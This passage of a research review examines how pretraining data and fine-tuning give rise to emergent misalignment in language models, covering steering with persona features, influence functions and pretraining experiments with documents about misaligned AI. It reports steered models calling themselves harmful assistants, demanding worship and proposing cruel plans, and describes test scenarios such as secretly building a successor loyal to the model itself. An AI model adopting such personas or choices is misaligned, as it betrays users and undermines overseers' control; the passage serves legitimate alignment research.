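Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature produces bad behaviour even before the narrow fine-tuning, so the feature was already connected to that behaviour. In another case, later training seems to have created the connection between a feature and a behaviour. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another, often after writing "Wait". They compared the base model Llama-3.1-8B with a reasoning model that DeepSeek made from it.

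The researchers collected the reasoning model's solutions to 300 problems and had GPT-4o mark where the solutions backtracked. To find activity that might lead to backtracking, they looked 8 to 13 tokens before each of these places, usually at the start of the preceding sentence. They averaged the model's activity there and subtracted the average over all comparable positions to get a direction. They then ran the same texts through the base model and calculated a direction in the same way. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

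The direction from the base model worked about as well as the reasoning model's own direction at making the reasoning model backtrack. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. Ward and colleagues conclude that reasoning training repurposed a representation the base model already had. The direction may represent something more abstract than backtracking, perhaps doubt about the current approach, which only the reasoning model has learned to act on.

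Any two sets of texts will differ in average activity along some direction, so finding one is weak evidence by itself. The controls are more informative, since directions calculated in the same way from deductive steps or from the set-up of a problem had much less effect. The backtracking direction also did not directly raise the probability of "wait" or "but", so its effect is not simply due to promoting those words. However, random noise also made "Wait" somewhat more frequent, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the model.

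The direction is also only part of the mechanism behind backtracking. It is active in much of the text the model writes, including where no backtracking follows, and the model sometimes backtracks when the direction is inactive. Ward and colleagues studied a single reasoning model and describe their result as an existence proof. But they extracted the direction from a base model, so instruction training cannot have created it.

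The behaviour in this case depends on both a representation from pretraining and something that later training added, which complicates the claim about use. If emergent misalignment worked this way, looking for evil features in a base model and steering with them could miss the relevant ones, because those features would have no harmful effect until after fine-tuning.

### Drawing conclusions from a new fact

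A model can also apply something learned in pretraining to information that appears only in fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on the sentence "John Doe lives in Tokyo", a language model can answer "Japanese" when asked what language people in John Doe's city speak. *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025) investigates which parts of the model make this possible.

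One proposed explanation is that three groups of components work together. Informative components store the new fact as a change in their weights. Upstream components process the prompt and pass on what is needed to retrieve the fact, here a representation of John Doe. Downstream components turn the retrieved fact into the answer, here Tokyo into Japanese. Only the informative components need to change during fine-tuning.

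Feng and colleagues identify each group of components with a score based on a measure R, such as the log-probability of the correct answer. To score a component as informative, they give it its fine-tuned weights, leave the rest of the model unchanged, and measure how much R rises. To score it as downstream, they keep its old weights but feed it the input it would receive in the fine-tuned model. If R rises, the component could already process the new fact before fine-tuning. To score it as upstream, they replace its output with a constant and measure how much R falls, once with fine-tuned weights in the later layers and once with the old weights. The score is the difference between the two falls.

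The researchers calculated these scores for a version of OLMo-7B from before the last stage of pretraining. For the question about John Doe's city, the informative components were in the early and middle layers at his name, and the downstream components were in later layers at the end of the prompt. The researchers also taught the model that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo, then asked for the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple. The model has to identify the city before it can use the new fact, and the informative components for this question were in the late layers.

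When the researchers fine-tuned only the early layers, the model could draw the first kind of conclusion but not the second. Fine-tuning only the late layers had the opposite result. The same sentence can therefore generalise differently depending on which layers store it.

Locating facts in this way is difficult. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025), which puts fine-tuned weights into a pretrained model at chosen places, gives different locations from methods that delete parts of the computation. The grafted models also sometimes put most of their probability on common words such as "the". Feng and colleagues found that a model often drew the conclusions only at certain learning rates.

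They also tested how the three groups come to work together, and propose that this happens when a model in pretraining is trained on a consequence of a fact it has already learned. If the model has learned that a person lives in Tokyo and is then trained on the sentence that people in that person's city speak Japanese, it can reduce its error by learning to process the stored fact. If it is trained on the consequence first, it has no stored fact to process and can only memorise the sentence.

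This explanation predicts that the order of the data matters. To test it, Feng and colleagues continued pretraining existing models on new facts and their consequences. When all the facts came after their consequences, the model failed to draw conclusions from facts it learned later. They found the effect in OLMo, Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They also transferred newly learned components into a model by adding and subtracting weights, and the model then drew counterfactual conclusions.

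The ordering experiment is stronger evidence about origin than finding a component in a finished model, because the researchers changed the training that produced the component. It also shows that the same documents in a different order can change how a model generalises, so a list of the documents in a pretraining set is not enough to predict this. However, these models had already been through most or all of their ordinary pretraining, so the experiment shows how a model can acquire such components but not how most of the existing ones formed.

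### Knowledge that carries over

A model may know many facts but generalise from only some of them. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, studied why by building new facts from ones the model already knew. They took a known relation, such as which continent a place is in, and gave each answer an arbitrary animal name. If Europe is "crab", then Paris is "crab" too. They fine-tuned the model on the animal names for some places and tested it on others, without mentioning the continents. A model that has learned "crab" for Paris can give the right answer for Munich only by using what the two cities have in common.

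Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured how well a simple linear classifier could predict each relation's answers from each model's activity at the subject's name. They compressed the activity to 16 dimensions and scored the classifier only on subjects excluded from its training. Across 70 relations, this score's correlation with accuracy after fine-tuning ranged from 0.87 to 0.92 in the 11 models tested. The models' ability to state the original facts was a poorer predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74.

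The linear theory predicts this. If the features of Paris and Munich both contain a strong component for Europe, then raising the score of "crab" for one city also raises it for the other. If the model can recall each city's continent but does not represent it in a common direction, there is no such overlap. Some of the fine-tuned models' mistakes support this account. When a model gave the wrong animal, the corresponding wrong continent was among the classifier's top three answers more often than chance. Mehri and Schütze attributed 21.5 per cent of the errors to the classifier's top answers, after sharing out those with more than one possible explanation, compared with 8.8 per cent when they shuffled the wrong answers.

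Instruction training does not seem necessary for this pattern, since the correlation was 0.87 in the base version of Qwen3.5-9B and 0.90 in the later version. But the evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not change how readable a relation was and then repeat the fine-tuning.

They also checked whether the relations that generalised best were those whose subjects are common in pretraining text. The correlations were still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for subject frequency, the size of the relation and the model's ability to recall it. The result could still be connected to the pretraining data, because the control counts only how often the subjects appear. In OLMo-7B and GPT-J, linear representations of a relation are closely associated with how often its subjects and objects, such as France and Paris, appear together in pretraining text. Text that pairs them could produce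 the structure that fine-tuning later builds on.

### Persona features in four open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) make the most direct attempt to connect features with text for emergent misalignment. They trained one copy of each of four open instruction-tuned models on subtly harmful medical advice and another on good medical advice, and did the same for law and security. They then compared the two copies with each other instead of with the original model. A feature that becomes more active only because the training data is about medicine should rise in both copies and cancel out.

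Most of the features that differed had no obvious connection with alignment, and many concerned conversation structure or particular words. Vetter and colleagues therefore read descriptions of the 200 features that had risen most in each subject and picked those that suggested jailbreaks, deception, sarcasm or harm. They also picked features for refusal and safety from those that had fallen most. About a fifth of the selected features caused misalignment when used to steer the aligned models.

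| Model | Features tested | Features that caused misalignment | Best result from steering | Results of fine-tuning on harmful advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 25.4–35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 16.7–27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 22.9–27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 20.7–26.7% |

The percentages are the shares of misaligned answers, out of 30 answers to each of the usual eight questions. The highest, 62.1 per cent, came from adding a Gemma 3 feature that activates on requests for an uncensored or evil assistant. The model's output then included descriptions of itself as a harmful assistant and proposals for cruel plans, sometimes labelled as hypothetical. In Gemma 2, one feature led to declarations that the whole world should worship the model, and another led to rules for how men and women should behave.

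The 62 per cent figure is the best result from 29 features tested at several strengths, so it is not typical. To find out what steering does in general, Vetter and colleagues also tested 50 features per model, chosen at random from those that had shifted most. The best results for these random features averaged 0.06 per cent in Gemma 2, 0.06 per cent in Llama and 0.20 per cent in Qwen, compared with 4.63, 2.22 and 3.28 per cent for the hand-picked features. These figures show that, in these three models, the content of a feature matters and merely disturbing the model is not enough. They do not cover Gemma 3, the model with the most striking result.

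Steering could also reduce the misalignment caused by fine-tuning, but the features that caused the most misalignment when added were not always the best to subtract. Subtracting the evil-assistant feature from Gemma 3 lowered the misalignment rate from 35.0 to 5.4 per cent after medical training, but only from 25.4 to 16.3 per cent after legal training. Subtracting a feature for briefings about AI colonisation worked better in both cases, although adding it had caused less misalignment. A feature can therefore produce misalignment when added without being the main cause of it in a particular fine-tuned model.

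Adding features that fine-tuning had suppressed also reduced misalignment. In Llama, adding a feature for an assistant's claims about its role reduced misalignment after medical training from 22.9 to 1.7 per cent. Instruction training is a plausible source of this feature, because it teaches a model to be an assistant. The misalignment may therefore depend on representations from both pretraining and instruction training, some amplified by fine-tuning and others suppressed.

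### Searching a million web pages

Vetter and colleagues next looked for text that activates the harmful features. The pretraining data of the four models is not public, so they used web pages from Dolma 3, an open dataset built for training the OLMo models. They sampled a million pages, split equally across 24 topics, and ran each model on them. For 23 of the features that had caused misalignment, they ranked the pages by the feature's average activity over all tokens, which favours pages that are relevant throughout over pages with a single striking word.

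Villains and domination came up repeatedly among the top 1,000 pages. Many described fictional characters, often on fan sites, while others dealt with coercion or submission. Some were not harmful, such as first-person accounts by people who had suffered abuse. The sarcasm features responded to pages with a mocking tone on very different subjects. Blogs and opinion pieces about politics or morality were also common.

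This variety would make it hard to remove the source of such a feature by filtering out harmful pages. A feature for mockery may come from film reviews and political columns, which a filter for dangerous content would not remove. If a villain feature comes from stories, removing its source would mean removing much ordinary literature.

The researchers checked the ranking by fine-tuning each model on the top 1,000 pages for one of its features. In 21 of the 23 cases, the feature became more active on the test prompts. If increases and decreases were equally likely, 21 or more increases would occur by chance only about three times in 100,000. But any training on opinionated web pages could move an assistant away from its usual polite style, which might make increases more likely. The result would be stronger evidence for the ranking if fine-tuning on random pages did not have the same effect.

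### Training on the pages

If the pages contain what fine-tuning on bad advice brings out, training on them might also cause misalignment. Vetter and colleagues tested this with one feature from each of Gemma 3, Gemma 2 and Llama. They took the top 50,000 pages and filtered them for quality and harmful content. For each page, a language model wrote a question that the page could answer. They kept the best 1,000 pairs of questions and pages. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, then removed web clutter such as links from the answers, with instructions to preserve their content and tone.

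Training on these human-written answers did not cause coherent misalignment. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6 per cent, in a Gemma 3 model that was also incoherent 32.1 per cent of the time. In one Llama run, 82.9 per cent of the answers were incoherent. Training on the raw pages as answers gave even worse results, and the models often produced text that looked like a web page.

The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini read each of the same pages and write a new question and answer with the same themes and tone. Training on 1,000 of these pairs made Gemma 3 give misaligned answers 10.4 per cent of the time and incoherent answers 9.6 per cent of the time. Training Gemma 2 on pairs based on the pages for Gemma 3's feature also made 10.8 per cent of its answers misaligned. These misalignment rates are well below those from training on harmful advice, but far above the original models'.

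Synthetic pairs based on random pages caused less misalignment than pairs based on the selected pages. At the higher of the two learning rates available for comparison, 4.0 per cent of Gemma 3's answers and 3.8 per cent of Gemma 2's were misaligned, compared with 10.4 and 6.3 per cent for the selected pages. Across both models and both learning rates, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.32 times as high with the selected pages (95 per cent confidence interval 1.53 to 3.51). But each condition had only one training run, and the answers were repeated responses to the same eight questions, so this interval understates the uncertainty.

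The comparison also varies both how the pages were found and how selectively they were chosen. Vetter and colleagues selected the 1,000 pairs from a much larger pool, partly by how strongly the page promoted harmful behaviour. They drew only 1,100 random pages and used nearly all of them for training, so they could not apply the same selection. Random pages chosen for equally harmful content might have closed some of the gap. The result shows that the content of the pages matters, but not how much the ranking by feature activity contributed.

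Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning ties a persona from pretraining to the assistant's role, and that the synthetic answers point to this persona efficiently. This agrees with the persona selection model, since an answer written in the Assistant's voice is evidence about the Assistant in a way that a page about a villain is not. The difference could also arise because human-written pages are so unlike a chat model's usual answers that training on them damages the model's ability to answer at all, before any change of character can appear.

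Wang and colleagues have evidence for this second explanation. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written material that included insecure code and wrong answers to mathematics questions, and found almost no misalignment in versions that stayed coherent, and little activity in the toxic persona. When GPT-4o lightly rewrote the answers in four of the datasets, the resulting models were more coherent and less misaligned. Model-written phrasing therefore does not cause misalignment by itself. In Vetter and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o-mini had also edited the human-written answers, so the deciding factor may be whether an answer reads like a direct reply.

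Vetter and colleagues knew of no case of fine-tuning on human data causing emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on the chemistry forum answers in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* may be one. These answers are already replies to questions, which would fit the idea that the form of the data matters more than who wrote it.

Even if training on 1,000 villain stories clearly failed to cause misalignment, villain stories could still have helped form the feature during pretraining. The model may already have learned its representation of a villain from the many stories in its pretraining data. In that case, 1,000 more would add little to the representation and would still not train the model to apply it to itself.

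### From "before fine-tuning" to "from pretraining"

These studies differ in how closely they tie a representation to pretraining. Ward and colleagues took their direction from a base model, Feng and colleagues located their components in an OLMo model that had not finished pretraining, and Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on the GPT-4o base model. In all three cases, the structure existed before instruction training.

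Vetter and colleagues' comparison does not establish this, because they found their features in instruction-trained models. The feature for evil assistants, for example, could come from jailbreak prompts on the web or from those that developers use in safety training. Running the same prompts and pages through the base versions of these models would show whether the feature responds to the same text there. If it does, one could then steer the base version with it.

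An autoencoder trained on a base model has the opposite weakness, because it can describe a change only in terms of features the base model already had. Suppose fine-tuning creates a new direction d* which lies partly along two old ones, so that d* = 0.6d₁ + 0.6d₂ + e, where e is at right angles to every direction in the autoencoder. If d*, d₁ and d₂ all have length 1 and the old two are at right angles to each other, then e has a squared length of 1 − 0.36 − 0.36 = 0.28. The comparison would show two old features becoming more active, but would miss 28 per cent of the new direction's squared length. This method therefore tends to make fine-tuning look like the amplification of old features. Steering provides some protection, because steering with an old feature that merely overlaps with the real cause should have a weaker effect.

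Using a stand-in corpus adds another gap, although the real data probably contains many similar pages, since developers draw heavily on the same web. Even with the real data, the ranking would be doubtful, because the text that activates a feature now may not be the text that created it. A feature might form from abusive forum posts and later respond just as strongly to villains in novels. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that their attribution is correlational.

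### Activation and influence

Influence functions are meant to answer the causal question that a ranking by activation leaves open, which is how the model would differ if a document had counted for more or less in training. Suppose that training has found the weights θ with the lowest average loss over N documents. If document z then receives a little extra weight ε, the best weights move by about

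Δθ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ g(z)

where g(z) is the gradient of the loss on z and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Any other quantity f, such as the activity of a feature or the log-probability of an answer, changes by about

−ε ∇f · H⁻¹ g(z)

Setting ε to −1/N approximates the effect of removing the document. The formula resembles the gradient overlap used earlier for fine-tuning, with a correction for how steeply the loss rises in each direction.

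The two methods can rank documents very differently. A much-quoted speech by a film villain may strongly activate a feature for villains, but if the model already predicts every word, the gradient g(z) is almost zero and so is the speech's influence. A document could also have a large influence on the feature without activating it much.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis and colleagues used influence functions to study how two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, answered factual questions and simple mathematics problems. Unlike Vetter and colleagues, they had access to the models' own pretraining data, and sampled 2.5 billion tokens from it. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and different questions depended on different documents. For mathematics problems, the most influential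 documents usually did not contain the answer. They often demonstrated a method in formulas or code, and the same documents tended to influence many problems of the same type.

This is evidence that models can learn a general procedure in pretraining and apply it to problems whose answers they have not memorised. It also suggests that searching pretraining data by subject can miss the documents behind a behaviour, because they may have little in common with it on the surface. For example, a page of code can help a model find the slope of a line.

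Influence functions have weaknesses of their own. A language model has far too many weights to calculate H exactly, so researchers approximate it. The method also needs a gradient for every document, whereas ranking by activation only requires running the model on the text. Even running the model took Vetter and colleagues up to about eight days for Gemma 3. Finally, the formula describes a small change at the end of training, but a feature may have formed much earlier.

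The most serious problem for a common theme such as villainy is that many documents have the same effect on the model. Suppose a model has a single weight θ and is trained on ten documents, with a loss of (θ − y)²/2 on each. Nine documents have y = 1 and one has y = 0, so the best value of θ is the average, 0.9. According to the formula, removing one of the nine lowers θ by 0.01, which suggests that removing all nine would lower it by 0.09, but θ would actually fall to 0. Each of the nine seems almost irrelevant because the other eight keep θ close to 0.9. A pretraining set with thousands of stories about villains could behave in the same way, and researchers would then see the effect of the stories only if they removed them together and retrained the model.

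## Experiments that change the pretraining data

The most direct way to test whether a behaviour comes from the pretraining data is to pretrain two otherwise identical models on different documents, give both the same later training, and compare their behaviour. If they differ by more than chance would explain, the documents caused the difference. Ranking web pages by how strongly they activate a feature cannot establish this.

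Two models pretrained on the same data still differ somewhat by chance, because pretraining starts from random weights and usually goes through the data in random order. If a behaviour score varies between such models with a standard deviation of 5 points, the gap between two single runs has a standard deviation √2 times as large, about 7 points, and roughly one pair in twenty will differ by 14 points or more. Repeated runs would allow researchers to estimate this variation, but few research groups can afford to pretrain a language model several times. A complete test of the hypothesis would also need measurements inside the models, because a difference in behaviour isn't enough to identify which representation changed.

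### Small models with known abilities

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) used small models so that they could pretrain many versions. In their main experiment, they pretrained a transformer on simple tasks with strings of letters, mostly counting how often the letter a occurred, and then fine-tuned it to count b's. In one version of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a, so the model could get every answer right by counting the a's as before and adding one. Jain and colleagues call a small change of this kind on top of an old ability a "wrapper".

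To see whether pretraining affects which method a model learns, Jain and colleagues varied how often the pretraining examples asked for a count of b's (0.1, 10 or 30 per cent of the time). They then tested the fine-tuned models on strings where the shortcut failed. Models that had often counted b's in pretraining learned to count them properly, even when the shortcut worked in most of the fine-tuning strings. Models that had rarely counted b's generally did well only where the shortcut worked. The same fine-tuning therefore led to different behaviour on new inputs, depending on the pretraining data. The models that had counted b's more often had also had more practice at the fine-tuning task, although Jain and colleagues note that these models' accuracy was not high before fine-tuning.

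The old ability usually remained beneath the wrapper. After fine-tuning at the lower of two learning rates, removing 5 to 15 neurons made a model count a's again and made it worse at counting b's. A linear classifier could still recover the number of a's from the model's internal activity. At the higher learning rate, models that had rarely seen b's lost some of this information.

Jain and colleagues then trained the models to count a's again. This took between 100 and 1,000 gradient steps in models that had often seen b's, and about 3,000 in models that had rarely seen them. A comparison model that had learned to count b's instead of a's in pretraining needed 4,500. The abstract describes the old ability as returning after "only a few gradient steps", which is fewer than in this experiment.

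In a further experiment, researchers pretrained models to write short children's stories in English with particular features, such as a plot twist, and then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. For comparison, they pretrained another model on the same kind of stories without any twists. Before further training, two of the fine-tuned versions and the comparison model each included twists in 12 per cent of their stories. After 30 steps of training on stories with twists, the share was 56 and 44 per cent in the fine-tuned versions and 31 per cent in the comparison model. After 300 steps, it was 69 and 81 per cent in the fine-tuned versions and 44 per cent in the comparison model, which had caught up by 3,000 steps.

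All but one of the percentages match a whole number of sixteenths, so each may rest on only 16 stories, in which case a gap of 25 points could easily be chance. The training error is stronger evidence, because it fell quickly in the fine-tuned models, within 30 to 300 steps, and never got as low in the comparison models. This supports the view that fine-tuning hid the ability instead of deleting it. But Jain and colleagues brought the ability back by training on it directly, whereas in emergent misalignment the behaviour appears after training on something else.

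### Text about AI systems

Large web datasets contain a great deal of writing about AI systems that deceive or overthrow their makers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Geodesic Research tested whether models trained on such writing behave like the AI systems it describes. Geodesic pretrained language models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training. The baseline model was trained on ordinary data. For a second model, a keyword filter removed text about AI. Two more were trained on the ordinary data plus synthetic documents about AI systems facing high-stakes choices, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. The AI systems chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

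The researchers measured behaviour with 4,174 questions, each of which describes a situation and offers an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the model has to design its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from published material on AI safety. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles, blog posts and podcasts, other language models wrote thousands of synthetic documents about AI systems in similar situations. The documents included research papers, news reports and film plots, and explained why the AI had chosen one action over the other. The remaining 1,503 questions were based on textbook chapters, and no documents were written for them.

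The base models answered after a prompt such as "You are an artificial intelligence (AI)". The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices, averaged over eight prompt formats that included both orders of the answers. It also includes models that received the synthetic documents only in mid-training, or only in an extra billion tokens at the end.

| Change to the data | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After later training, article questions |
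|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7 | 39.6 | 34.9 |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9 | 21.7 | 30.8 |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.9 |
| Misaligned AI added in mid-training | 67.2 | 59.8 | 44.6 |
| Misaligned AI added at the end | 73.5 | 67.9 | 45.7 |
| Aligned AI added throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 13.2 |
| Aligned AI added in mid-training | 6.0 | 4.3 | 24.2 |
| Aligned AI added at the end | 0.9 | 0.6 | 15.2 |

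Documents about aligned AI had by far the clearest effect. When the researchers added them throughout, misaligned choices on the article questions fell from about 45 to 9 per cent. Each model was trained only once, because a run takes about 20,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $35,000, and the published error bars cover only the different prompt formats. By the formula above, a gap this large would arise by chance in one pair out of twenty if s were about 13 points. For the rise from 45 to 51 per cent in the model with documents about misaligned AI, an s of about 2 points would be enough. The researchers also added the documents about aligned AI to filtered data at the same three stages, and all six models trained with these documents made misaligned choices less than 10 per cent of the time. Several of the six share a pretraining run, so they are not independent tests, but together they make a chance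 result unlikely.

The baseline's 45 per cent is harder to interpret because guessing would give 50. If a model in effect guesses on a share b of the questions and makes the misaligned choice on a share m of the rest, its score is

b/2 + (1 − b)m

With b = 0.8 and m = 0.25, this gives 45 per cent. The baseline model could therefore often fail to interpret the question, but usually select the aligned action when it succeeds. Guessing cannot explain scores of 9 or 73.5 per cent.

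The filter provides weaker evidence about how ordinary writing on AI affects a model. It flagged 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data, which the researchers replaced by repeating other documents. They designed it to miss as little as possible, so it removed any document with a term such as "OpenAI" or "neural networks", along with many that merely mentioned a robot and used a word like "dangerous". One removed document was a news report about a public meeting on military ethics. The filter therefore removed much neutral technical and political writing as well as portrayals of bad AI, and the absence of either could have contributed to the filtered model's lower score.

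### After further training

All the models then received the same instruction training on about 2.15 million conversations, followed by training on pairs of better and worse answers. The gap between the baseline and the model with aligned documents throughout shrank from 35.5 to 21.7 points. With a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the gap was 24.2 points. The effect of the documents also persisted after a further 728 million tokens of fine-tuning on Python and multiple-choice questions.

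This was a fairly weak test of whether the differences between the models persist through later training. The safety examples in the instruction training mostly concerned toxic or dangerous requests from users, while the evaluation concerned deception and power-seeking by the AI itself. The researchers also did not use reinforcement learning, which developers now rely on heavily. Safety training aimed at the same behaviour as the evaluation might have made the models behave more similarly.

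Documents about misaligned AI had a less predictable effect. When the researchers added them throughout pretraining, the model made fewer misaligned choices after later training than the baseline did (26.9 against 34.9 per cent). The researchers suggest that a model may be easier to train out of a bad behaviour if it has already learned about it. The difference could also be due to chance, since they did not repeat the runs. Part of the change came before instruction training. The model's misalignment rate dropped sharply early in mid-training, although the share of misaligned documents stayed the same, and the researchers found no clear explanation for this.

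The timing results complicate the claim that the behaviour comes from representations built up over the whole of pretraining. Models that received the documents at the end saw about 500 million tokens of them, less than a tenth as many as models that received them throughout, yet their base-model scores moved further. One interpretation is that the model learned general concepts of AI, honesty and power during most of pretraining, and that a short final stage was enough to link them. The documents would then act much like fine-tuning data, even though the model was still learning from ordinary text. After later training, the model that received aligned documents throughout did slightly better than the one that received them at the end, but a 2-point gap between single runs is weak evidence of a real difference.

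### A general disposition or statements about AI?

The synthetic documents could have produced these results in two ways. They might have changed a representation of good conduct that the model uses in many situations. Or the model might have learned a statement, roughly that AI systems choose the safe option when tempted, and applied it when told that it was an AI. Something similar to the second happened in the Pangolin experiment, where a model answered in German because it had learned that an assistant named Pangolin answers in German.

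The misalignment rate on the textbook questions fell from 39.6 to 5.9 per cent even though no documents matched them, which rules out simple memorisation of individual scenarios. But the same model wrote both sets of questions. Like the other set, the textbook questions ask what an AI does when misconduct would be useful to it, and one general statement about AI systems would answer nearly all of them.

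The researchers also added 5,219 works of fiction rewritten to include a good AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. These reduced misalignment much less than the targeted documents, which suggests that general portrayals of good AI are not enough. However, most of a novel is about other things, so the model had fewer sentences about AI conduct to learn from. In another set of 28,872 stories, the virtuous character was an entity named only by a special token. When the researchers told the model that it was this entity, it made fewer misaligned choices than the baseline. Pretraining text can therefore shape how a model plays characters other than an AI assistant, although the model could still be relying on facts it learned about a named character.

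Personality questionnaires provide some evidence that the effect was narrow. The base model trained on aligned documents scored lower for Machiavellianism and psychopathy than the baseline, but hardly differed in broad traits such as extraversion. Later training removed most of the differences in the negative traits.

The narrow fine-tuning tests give mixed evidence on whether the questions measure only beliefs about AI. After training on harmful advice about medicine, money or sport, all the models chose misaligned actions much more often on the same questionnaire. The advice contained no new statements about AI, so the questions must also measure something broader. Yet the aligned documents gave no consistent protection. After fine-tuning on risky financial advice, the model trained on them proposed absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. If the documents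 had formed a robust general disposition towards good conduct, they should have limited the spread of misalignment at least somewhat. Learned expectations about AI systems therefore explain the results better than a general change of character does. Such expectations are still representations from pretraining, but they would explain a much narrower range of unexpected behaviour.

Filtering out one group of documents tests the origin of technical knowledge better than the origin of a disposition, because many of the remaining documents can also supply the disposition. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025), which also supplied the pretrained baseline for *Alignment Pretraining*, showed that careful filtering can leave a model without knowledge of a chosen technical subject. A model cannot easily reconstruct a laboratory procedure from unrelated text, but it can work out how an AI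 might behave from text about people. The filtered model in *Alignment Pretraining* still made misaligned choices on 31 per cent of the article questions.

### An artificial world with two answers

A small artificial language allows much larger changes to the pretraining data. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* uses a language whose basic unit is a "step", which plays the role of an idea. There are 64 steps, and each has a small grammar that can express it as several different strings of two to five tokens. A domain, which corresponds to a subject such as medicine, consists of 16 steps and a set of probabilities for which step comes next. To write a prompt, the researchers take a random walk of three to six steps through a domain. The model receives only a task label followed by the tokens for those steps.

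Each task is a rule for choosing the answer from the walk, and each rule has two permitted variants. In the easiest task, variant 1 selects the last step of the walk and variant 2 selects the first. In the hardest, a fixed division splits all the steps into two sets. Variant 1 selects every step in the walk that belongs to the first set, and variant 2 selects the rest. For a walk through steps 4, 25 and 46, the easiest task has the answers 46 and 4. If 4 and 46 belong to the first set and 25 to the second, the hardest task has the answers "4, 46" and "25". This task is harder because the model has to learn which set each step belongs to.

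The researchers call variant 1 aligned and variant 2 misaligned, but neither is better or more harmful than the other. They pretrained GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, from scratch on 96 cells, each combining one of eight domains with one of twelve tasks. They then fine-tuned it to give variant 1 in every cell. Finally, they trained it on variant 2 in a single cell for eight steps of 16 examples each, and measured how often it gave variant 2 in the other 95 cells.

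They did this with four models, in which variant 2 made up 32.5, 55, 77.5 or 100 per cent of the pretraining answers. When the final training used the hardest task, the average rate of variant 2 in the other cells rose from about 7 per cent in the model with the lowest share to about 15 per cent in the model with the highest. As a fraction of the rate in the trained cell, it rose from 20 to 37 per cent. These figures imply that the rate in the trained cell rose only from about 35 to 41 per cent, so most of the increase came from greater spread to the other cells. When the final training used the easiest task, the average was between 15 and 18 per cent in all four models.

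The researchers conclude that a model may need the misaligned variant of a hard task in its pretraining data to form the representations that let the misalignment spread. For an easy task, it may form them without much exposure. The experiment is the most direct evidence that pretraining data can affect how far the effects of narrow fine-tuning spread, but several of its features limit that evidence.

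Raising the share of variant 2 also lowers the share of variant 1. The pretraining data for the model with 100 per cent variant 2 contained none of the aligned answers, so the model may have learned them less firmly and lost them more easily. Keeping the number of variant 1 examples fixed while adding variant 2 would separate the effect of adding variant 2 from the effect of removing variant 1.

The average, as defined in the paper's appendix, also doesn't subtract how often each model gave variant 2 before the final training. A model pretrained mostly on variant 2 could have kept giving some variant 2 answers after the aligned fine-tuning, which would look like spread. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because leftover answers should have raised the averages for both the easy and hard tasks. Both tests began from the same four models and averaged over almost the same cells. Ruling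 out chance would still take repeated runs, and the researchers report only one model for each share.

The variants have no meaning, which matters more for the comparison with chat models. This world has no characters who both tend to choose the first step of a walk and give cruel advice, so the experiment cannot test whether fine-tuning selects a persona. It can still show how a rule spreads between inputs that share computations.

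### The same grid in ordinary language

To see whether real language models show similar patterns, the researchers built a grid from three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four kinds of request (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). Each cell had 4,100 training prompts, each with a harmful and a safe answer. They fine-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families on the harmful answers in one cell at a time. Misalignment usually spread more to the same kind of request on a new subject than to a new kind of request on the same subject.

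The artificial world has a similar pattern. In a simpler version with five domains, training on one task in one domain raised the rate of variant 2 for that task to 84–93 per cent in all five domains. The rate rose by 59 to 78 percentage points for one related task and barely changed for another task with a different kind of rule. This similarity makes the artificial world a more credible model of how behaviour spreads, but the natural-language experiments did not vary pretraining, so they cannot confirm its effect.

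After fine-tuning, some kinds of request draw more misaligned answers than others, partly because they leave more room for a harmful answer. Another language model rated 240 prompts on this before seeing any answers, and the prompts it rated higher drew more misaligned answers.

The pattern also persisted when a model learned from a misaligned teacher's token probabilities instead of from harmful examples. When the teacher had been trained on bad medical tutoring, its Qwen3-14B student was misaligned on 45.2 per cent of finance tutoring prompts and 25.8 per cent of sports summaries. The figures were almost the same (42.8 and 26.5 per cent) when a different misaligned model wrote the text to which the teacher assigned probabilities. The student and teacher started from the same model, so these results fit the theory that the direction of change depends on the teacher, while the text affects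 how much of it the student picks up. They do not show whether that direction began in pretraining.

### Poems before harmful advice

In *Metaphors are a Source of Cross-Domain Misalignment of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Shu and colleagues (2026) changed the data at a much later point. They propose that metaphors, by describing one thing in terms of another, help harm to spread between subjects. The word "bypass", for example, can refer to a physical obstacle, a medical rule or a security control. They think the persona features that Wang and colleagues found result from the misalignment rather than cause it.

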